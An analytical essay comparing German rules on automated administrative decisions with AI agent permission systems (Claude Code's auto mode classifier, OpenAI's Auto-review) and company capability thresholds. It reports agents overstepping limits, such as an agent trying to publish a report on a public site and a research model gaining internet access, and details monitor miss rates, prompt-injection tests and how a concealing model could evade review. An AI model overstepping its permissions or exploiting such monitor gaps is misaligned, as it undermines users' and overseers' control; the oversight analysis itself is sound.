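Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which Covilla describes, allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The section's text, in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, has no severity threshold. Discretion here means a choice about what to do, such as whether to impose a penalty. A margin of assessment means freedom to judge whether a legal condition holds, as when examiners grade an oral exam, and courts review such judgments only lightly.

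Notices about the broadcasting fee, a flat household charge for public radio and television, fit this rule well. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which lets broadcasters automate the notices, repeats the condition that there be no discretion or margin of assessment.

A 2024 document from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, discusses a plan to let the aviation authority register drone operators automatically and send them automated bills. The authority could not yet automate the bills because the fee regulation set a range, and someone had to choose an amount within it. Section 35a required a person to make that choice, even though hardly anyone would call a registration fee a serious harm. The obvious solution is to replace the range with a fixed fee, which moves the choice from a clerk to whoever writes the regulation.

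Much of the case for the German rule is that automation lets civil servants concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that need human judgment and empathy, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) write in *Germany*. The Administrative Procedure Act supports this by requiring authorities that use automation to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated procedure would miss.

The rule is not universal even in Germany. Tax and social security law apply a more flexible test, which lets authorities automate a decision when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. A fixed calculation involves no discretion but can still do serious damage if the formula is wrong, as happened in the Australian debt scheme discussed under "Harm that adds up below the threshold".

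### A small fine with a hardship exception

Suppose a city fines people €40 for renewing a permit late, and the law says the authority "may waive the fine in cases of hardship". Assume the fine is an administrative decision, since criminal penalties have separate rules. Compare it with a demand to repay €20,000 of a subsidy, where the law sets the amount by a fixed formula with no exceptions.

| | €40 fine, waiver possible | €20,000 demand, fixed formula |
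| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | Software needs an exception, usually a law with safeguards | The same |
| Canada's scale | Probably level 1 or 2, so software may decide everything, including hardship | Could reach level 3, where an official makes the final decision |
| Section 35a | An official must decide on the waiver | Software may decide, if a law permits it |

Canada's scale and the German rule give nearly opposite results. The Canadian approach assigns officials to the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. But it lets software assess hardship, and it estimates harm by what a typical person would lose. For someone with €50 left until the end of the month, €40 may be the food budget. The German approach protects that person but takes up an official's time, and it gives no extra protection to someone wrongly billed €20,000.

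A small change of wording could defeat the German protection. If the law said the authority "must" waive the fine in cases of hardship, the authority would no longer have discretion in the German sense. There might be no margin of assessment either, because courts usually treat a term like "hardship" as having one correct interpretation, which they can check in full. Section 35a would then seem to let software decide who is suffering hardship if some law permitted the automation, and that would still be machine discretion.

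The city could also have software send every fine and an official read the requests for a waiver. This satisfies section 35a if the law treats the waiver as a separate decision, and it costs little because most people will pay without requesting one. It works less well for people who don't understand the letter or are too overwhelmed to answer it, and they are probably more likely than most to qualify for the waiver.

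## Letting a classifier approve an agent's low-risk actions

A benefits office may let software make one decision about a person each year, but a coding agent such as Claude Code can propose hundreds of actions in an afternoon, and each has to be allowed or blocked. The AI model inside the agent only writes out a proposed action, such as a command to delete a folder. An ordinary program carries out the command, and can hold it back until a person, a rule or another model approves it.

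Claude Code has six permission modes, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Also editing files and simple file commands inside the project |
| Plan | Reading and exploring, with no edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Everything, unless a second AI model blocks it |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; the program refuses the rest |
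| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no second model checking |

Until August 2026, new sessions started in manual mode unless the user chose otherwise.

### How users avoid the prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so users' settings files are more informative. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command at all. Another 43% allowed any command that starts with a given word, such as "python", which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write any Python program. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule made it far too broad. The share with such rules was growing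 by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

People also approve more freely as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers usage from before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

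That is plausible, but other explanations would also fit the data. Someone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was a heavy user, and may have been more trusting from the start. A turn without prompts can also contain many more actions, so a higher rate of interruption per turn could still mean less supervision per action. Data from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models is less reassuring. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% on the most complex ones. Complexity isn't the same as severity, but the most complex tasks included finding unknown security flaws, so a severity-tiered exemption would normally aim for more supervision of that group.

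### The three tiers of auto mode

Auto mode is meant for people who would otherwise switch the prompts off. It sorts actions into three tiers.

The first contains actions that are always allowed. These are actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit, such as running a code formatter. While auto mode is on, the program suspends the broad rules described above but keeps the narrow ones. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let a destructive variant of a familiar command through unchecked. Users can turn on a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the second model.

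The second tier covers edits inside the project folder. The user can inspect and undo these later with version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. That safeguard is missing in a folder without version control, and it is weak for files that take effect before anyone looks at them. Anthropic therefore keeps a list of protected paths and sends edits to them to the third tier. The list includes scripts that run automatically when someone saves a version, the settings of common code editors, and Claude Code's own settings.

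The third tier is everything else: other shell commands, web requests, outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the computer, and starting more agents. A second model, the classifier, checks each action before it runs. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

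In the original design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action. But if the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

In auto mode, the agent is also instructed to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, unless the task relies on them. This adds to machine discretion separately from any change to permission prompts. An agent that is unsure which of two databases the user means may well ask in manual mode, but is more likely to choose one itself in auto mode. The classifier only checks whether the resulting action looks dangerous or unauthorised.

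### Block rules, exceptions and consent

At launch, the classifier had more than twenty block rules in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent had no reason to trust, and skipping reviews or interfering with other people's work. A short list of exceptions allowed harmless actions that technically matched a rule, such as installing packages the project already listed.

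The rules now have an order of precedence. A few "hard" rules block an action whatever the user has said. The others are "soft", so a listed exception or a user's request for exactly that action can override them. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user makes it a standing permission.

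Approval therefore depends on the user's choice as well as on severity. As with semi-autonomous weapons in the US directive, an act that could do serious damage can go ahead because a person chose it. But a weapons operator marks the target on a screen, while the classifier has to infer from a conversation whether the user chose this act or only something vaguely like it.

A user can also restrict the agent in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until a later message lifts the restriction. But the program doesn't store the restriction as a rule, so it can be lost if the program drops the message when condensing a long conversation.

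If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. The pause brings in the user at a sensible time, after something has gone wrong repeatedly, but the user may have got used to approving everything.

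Some sessions run unattended, so there is nobody to ask. In the March design, the program shut down these sessions when they reached the limit. Under the current rules, it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Dangerous steps should still fail, but the agent can now keep attempting them.

### The error rates from March 2026

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

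| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 in 10,000 actions to 40, but it also more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. No technical constraint forced Anthropic to make this tradeoff. A company that cared only about safety could have used the fast filter alone, though with that many false alarms, many of its users would probably have gone back to bypass mode.

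The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 were actions that an Anthropic employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The rate is also per dangerous action, and such actions are rare. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and overreaches once in every thousand, the classifier would miss one overreach about every twelve days.

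In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistakenly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

Anthropic called switching to auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who had been skipping all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

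### From an option to the default

Auto mode went from a preview to the normal way of using Claude Code in under eight months.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 24 March | Opt-in research preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Generally available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces it as the default in most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week |
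| By 12 November | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

At launch, an administrator had to approve auto mode before a team could use it (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*). Auto mode later became available unless an administrator turned it off. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that the August default took effect on schedule. The source for the last step is *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an outside guide, which also lists exceptions. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions of organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health data privacy law.

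The October step reaches people who have never written code. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* had announced the merger of its chat app with Cowork, an agent that carries out whole tasks, so these people can now hand it work. Much of the case for auto mode depends on programmers' habits and tools. Office workers seldom keep their documents and emails under version control, and they can't undo a message that has reached a customer. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the test results it published in August are for Claude Code only.

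Anthropic has consistently told people to review high-stakes changes themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August article announcing the new default still recommended reviewing changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on, and the November documentation repeats the advice for "sensitive operations". But Anthropic's advice on isolation weakened. At launch it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can't spread. By September its documentation listed the isolation needed as "None", with a sandbox as an extra layer of defence.

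The default applies to everyone who does nothing, so the warning helps only users who read it and know which of their tasks are high-stakes. A user who wants to follow the warning can switch to manual mode for the risky part of a job, or write a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands, such as every push. These rules match a command's wording, so the same action written another way may not trigger the prompt. The warning is not the only protection, because the classifier also blocks production deployments by default.

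### What widened and what tightened

Machine discretion has widened mostly because auto mode now covers more plans and products, and reaches people who never asked for it. Proof also became slightly weaker, because an administrator who once had to approve auto mode now has to object to it.

The threshold has moved in both directions. The classifier's permissions have widened most clearly for pushing changes to a project's main branch, the version everyone else builds on. It at first blocked all direct pushes there, then allowed routine ones. By default, it now allows pushes to any branch of the project except those whose names mark them for publication, though it still checks what each push contains.

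Anthropic also tightened auto mode by adding the hard rules. The built-in hard rule forbids sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do this now have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Under the earlier rules, a clear enough instruction could have cleared the block. However, the rule works only when the classifier recognises a leak, and in March it missed 5.7% of the synthetic ones. Users can also remove the rule by replacing the built-in list with their own.

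Anthropic has also added many soft rules, several at a time, in successive versions of the program. The classifier now blocks the agent from merging code that no human has approved, disabling security tests, or altering its own session records.

In September the classifier still decided whether to allow commands that would delete something like the user's whole home directory. Under the rules Anthropic published by late November, the program asks the user, waits two minutes, and refuses if nobody answers. If there is no terminal to show the prompt, it refuses immediately. Anthropic thus returned the decision from a model to a person for the kind of act where a mistake would be worst. Users can still hand these decisions back to the classifier, and people in bypass mode can remove the prompt altogether with a setting called CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

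The public record has not obviously shrunk. Anyone with the program can print the full list of built-in rules, but the August article gave no new figures for false alarms or real overreaching actions, the two rates that mattered most in March.

Whether auto mode gives the agent more discretion depends on what the user did before. It adds a check for people who used bypass mode, but people who read every prompt no longer decide on actions that now run without one, and the new block rules only limit how many of those there are. The change of default mostly affects people who had never chosen a mode. It is least likely to move bypass users, for whom auto mode is most clearly an improvement, because those who had set bypass mode as their default keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch, and users can still start a session with the bypass flag.

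### The evidence for the new default

Anthropic's main evidence is the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that testers had approved and missed 6 that testers had refused. Both missed another 110. On these numbers, adding human review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

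The design is good for comparing the two because both faced identical commands, and the testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The gap is also far too large to be chance. But the study measured only habitual review. Testers told to look for dangerous commands would surely have caught more, though the study can't show how many more because it had no such group.

Anthropic also chose commands that were "clearly dangerous", which a classifier with a list of dangerous things should be good at catching. Actions that are dangerous only because the user didn't intend them are harder for it to catch, and the best figure for those is still the 17% from March.

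The testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, while the classifier's stayed flat. The obvious explanation is fatigue. Part of the drop could instead come from which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click through quickly see more, and Anthropic does not mention randomising when the dangerous prompt appeared. I doubt this accounts for a fall of more than two-thirds, but it could make the effect of fatigue look larger than it is.

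The second piece of evidence comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow such use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on Anthropic's severity scale, the level of deleting production data.

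This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but weaker. Auto mode was still optional, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in the work they did. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto sessions, and the ranking would reverse. I made up those flagging rates, and the real ones may be equal. Without the real rates, the figures show only that auto mode's flagged sessions were milder, which is encouraging but doesn't show that auto mode caused less harm.

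At Gusto, a payroll company, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

The evidence as a whole makes a decent case that the classifier does better than a person who has stopped reading the prompts, as most people facing hundreds of them probably have. Comparing the classifier with habitual review is fair for those people but wrong for someone about to change a hospital's billing system, which is presumably why Anthropic kept its advice.

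### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. The tiers depend first on where an action takes place. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a confined area where it can edit the project's files and run commands but can't use the network. It needs approval only to act outside the sandbox. With Auto-review on, a second agent gives or refuses that approval instead of the user.

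*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of the 10,000, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users were interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

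The reviewer's approval rate, 99.1% in a larger sample, is higher than that of Claude Code's human users, so a high approval rate alone is poor evidence that nobody is paying attention.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged. That is accurate about what Codex may do without review, but less reassuring about machine discretion, since a model made 713 decisions that a person would otherwise have made. These decisions are not all minor, as OpenAI says the reviewer can approve high-risk actions if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Severity is therefore only part of the test here too.

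Anthropic's original classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's actions, while OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. The extra context should help OpenAI's reviewer identify what the user wants, but it also exposes the reviewer to more misleading text. OpenAI's version also stops sooner in a long turn, after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

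OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, while Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of real ones. Because the two tests used different kinds of cases, the difference is weak evidence of which system is better. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it.

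OpenAI's researchers found the same kind of over-broad rules as Anthropic did. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run any command that began with "python", and one employee had permanently allowed it to start a second copy of itself with the safeguards off.

The biggest difference is the default reviewer. In OpenAI's documentation from May, the user was still the reviewer unless they chose Auto-review. OpenAI's changes in August were mixed. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes new, safer Auto-review settings for models with strong hacking skills. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the sandbox now blocks a request when it can't work out whether the rules allow it. But OpenAI also retired a stricter policy that made Codex ask before running any command that wasn't on a trusted list.

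### Tests by outside firms

Two outside firms have tested auto mode, both at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. The classifier at first missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. On retest cases that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This suggests that the improvement was not limited to the examples Anthropic was shown. The cases were deliberately malicious, so the 12% and 7% miss rates don't apply to ordinary use.

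Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text on a web page or in a file to try to take control of the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This is a good result for Claude, but it shows almost nothing about auto mode because the models themselves resisted the attacks and left the classifier hardly anything to catch. With the safeguards off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if Trajectory Labs ran the same three models. OpenAI's figures show more about the value of a reviewer, since attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and less than a third as often with Auto-review. The comparison between the companies may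 also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

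## Company thresholds for releasing models and for military use

Claude Code's classifier judges one action at a time. AI companies also judge whole models before release, using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. Companies keep their heaviest safeguards for models that could help cause a catastrophe. They can release a model below the threshold with ordinary precautions, so this is also a severity-tiered exemption, though the harms are far larger than a deleted database. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

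### From a test score to a safeguard

Anthropic sets one of its thresholds at the point where a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Nobody can test that directly, so testers quiz the model on laboratory problems, ask experts to probe it for dangerous advice, or compare the plans that novices write with and without its help. Staff then judge whether the results show that the model has this ability. If so, the company adds filters that block dangerous answers and guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.

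These tests are better at clearing a model than at showing it is dangerous. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus won't guide anyone through making one, but a model that answers them all may still not be able to provide that guidance. Once models pass every test, the company has to rely on judgement. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes how this happened to Anthropic in February 2026. Claude had passed most of the tests of autonomy, so Anthropic based its decision mostly on a survey of 16 of its staff. They probably knew the model's weaknesses better than any benchmark could show, but the opinions of 16 employees are weak evidence for a decision about their employer's duties.

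### The three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still listed as current on the company's policy page in early December. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for automated research. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must both approve a decision only if it rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

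OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, for models that make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one, for models that open new routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. An internal advisory group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules, so parts of the 2025 text may be out of date.

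Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called "critical capability levels", and version 3.1 added a lower set, "tracked capability levels", in some domains. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a documented argument that the model is safe enough (a "safety case") before broad deployment. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and notes that the company relies on its own judgement.

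| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the threshold | Release with ordinary safeguards; regular risk reports still cover the model | Release without the safeguards for High models | Release without the full critical-level safeguards, though some apply earlier |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on an internal group's advice | Internal governance body |
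| Threshold for AI research | Models could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: like giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automated research | In the 2025 version: AI substantially speeds up progress, or could replace any team working on AI at similar cost |

Like providers under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, all three companies classify their own models, but they also write the thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that such frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Regulators can therefore hold a company to its framework, but the company can still rewrite it.

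None of the three frameworks limits how much a model below the thresholds may do without human approval. A company can release such a model as a chatbot or as an agent that works unattended for a week, and rely on permission settings for supervision.

### Autonomy as a danger in itself

AI companies' early frameworks listed autonomy as a danger separate from the harm a model might use it to cause. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had one for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models on "model autonomy".

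All of these thresholds were gone within about 18 months. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its own into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would undergo more tests but would no longer automatically get stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not need them. Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy level in February 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its model autonomy category with AI self-improvement and moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research topics without thresholds. It also stopped tracking mass manipulation in that revision, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported.

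There is a good argument for removing the thresholds, since working alone for hours is not harmful in itself and a threshold that every useful agent crosses would provide little information. But the companies removed them just as they began selling agents, and the removal widened the range of models they could release without extra safeguards.

Anthropic has since restored some of what it removed. Its sabotage threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. This is a better test than self-replication because it accounts for where a model is used as well as what it can do. OpenAI's 2025 revision also gave more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this much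 better than before, but finds the planned safeguards inadequate and the framework unclear about how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

### How Anthropic's threshold for AI research moved

Anthropic logs each revision of its policy, so the history of this threshold is unusually easy to follow.

| Date | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
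| March 2025 | It splits the threshold in two: automating entry-level research work, and dramatically speeding up progress |
| 10 February 2026 | It finds that Claude Opus 4.6 is below the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out is "becoming increasingly difficult" |
| 24 February 2026 | It rewrites the policy, and the entry-level threshold disappears |
| 2 April 2026 | It specifies that AI must double the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers |
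| 8 July 2026 | It specifies that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing |
| 10 November 2026 | It reports that it has met the threshold |

The February rewrite raised the threshold a long way, from a model that could do a junior researcher's job to models that could replace the whole research staff or double the pace of the field. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it could barely rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic kept much of the reporting that the old threshold would have triggered. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models and how it had dealt with them. Anthropic had already promised such reports for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and the new policy requires risk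 reports every three to six months.

The April wording makes the threshold harder to reach than it may sound. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' output wouldn't necessarily achieve that, since they may still have to wait for chips.

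The July change settled an unclear case in the company's favour. If AI tools would have doubled the pace of progress but a chip shortage held it to its old rate, the threshold is not met, even though AI may be doing a large share of the research. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI development keeps speeding up, and a steady pace is not evidence of one. This reasoning is coherent, but it also means that Anthropic could hand much of its research to its models without crossing the threshold, as long as they could not replace the staff entirely.

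### Crossing a threshold by forecast

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed".

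An estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of two, but it is far too rough for the difference to matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's wider study, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Because the threshold is in the middle of that range, the company can choose whether to treat it as crossed.

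On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. These statements are compatible because the policy counts doublings that Anthropic expects as well as those it observes. Using forecasts is sensible here, since a faster trend shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is done. Because the wording was flexible, Anthropic declared the threshold met earlier than it would have under a strict reading of the data.

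Outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is fair, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that matters most for this threshold.

### What a crossed threshold requires

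According to GovAI, under Anthropic's first policy the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since its February 2026 rewrite, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's own plan for automated research includes logging all critical AI development, using AI to search those logs for threats, doing more ambitious security research, and systematically testing Claude's behaviour. An outside reviewer must also examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model above the threshold. But making a strong argument that no user, employee or AI system could cause a catastrophe with the model is only a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

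The policy requires Anthropic to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. If a close rival lacks strong safeguards, Anthropic may proceed, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a real problem, and because of it Anthropic might not have kept a promise to stop regardless of what others did. In October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among Anthropic's failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Calvin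 and Amodei can both be right, since the flexibility may be useful but also means that crossing a threshold no longer stops anything by itself.

A similar clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

### Safeguards that companies did add

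Thresholds have led companies to add safeguards, mostly against biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger filters and security because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, though it had not confirmed this. In July 2025 OpenAI also added safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added precautions for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an early-warning level for biological weapons. All three companies chose caution when they were uncertain, which counts against the view that companies always classify their own models in their own favour. However, none of them had to withhold a product, so they gave up fairly little by being cautious.

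Adding a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it covers every use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure, in its August risk report, that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. For those eleven months, contractors had an exemption that the policy had not given them. This was less dangerous than one might assume from the number of chats, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public.

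In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was one of the costliest steps of the year, and no threshold triggered it. OpenAI's frontier training now has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review, supported by a safety case, before staff can use it outside research, and again before release. These changes tighten OpenAI's rules for the period before release, which release thresholds don't cover even though a model can already do damage inside the company.

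In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. No incident prompted the delay. Because these steps are voluntary, Anthropic can reverse them, which makes them weaker than a binding threshold would be, but they have already caused more delay than any threshold did.

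### METR's review of the sabotage threshold

Anthropic's August report also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

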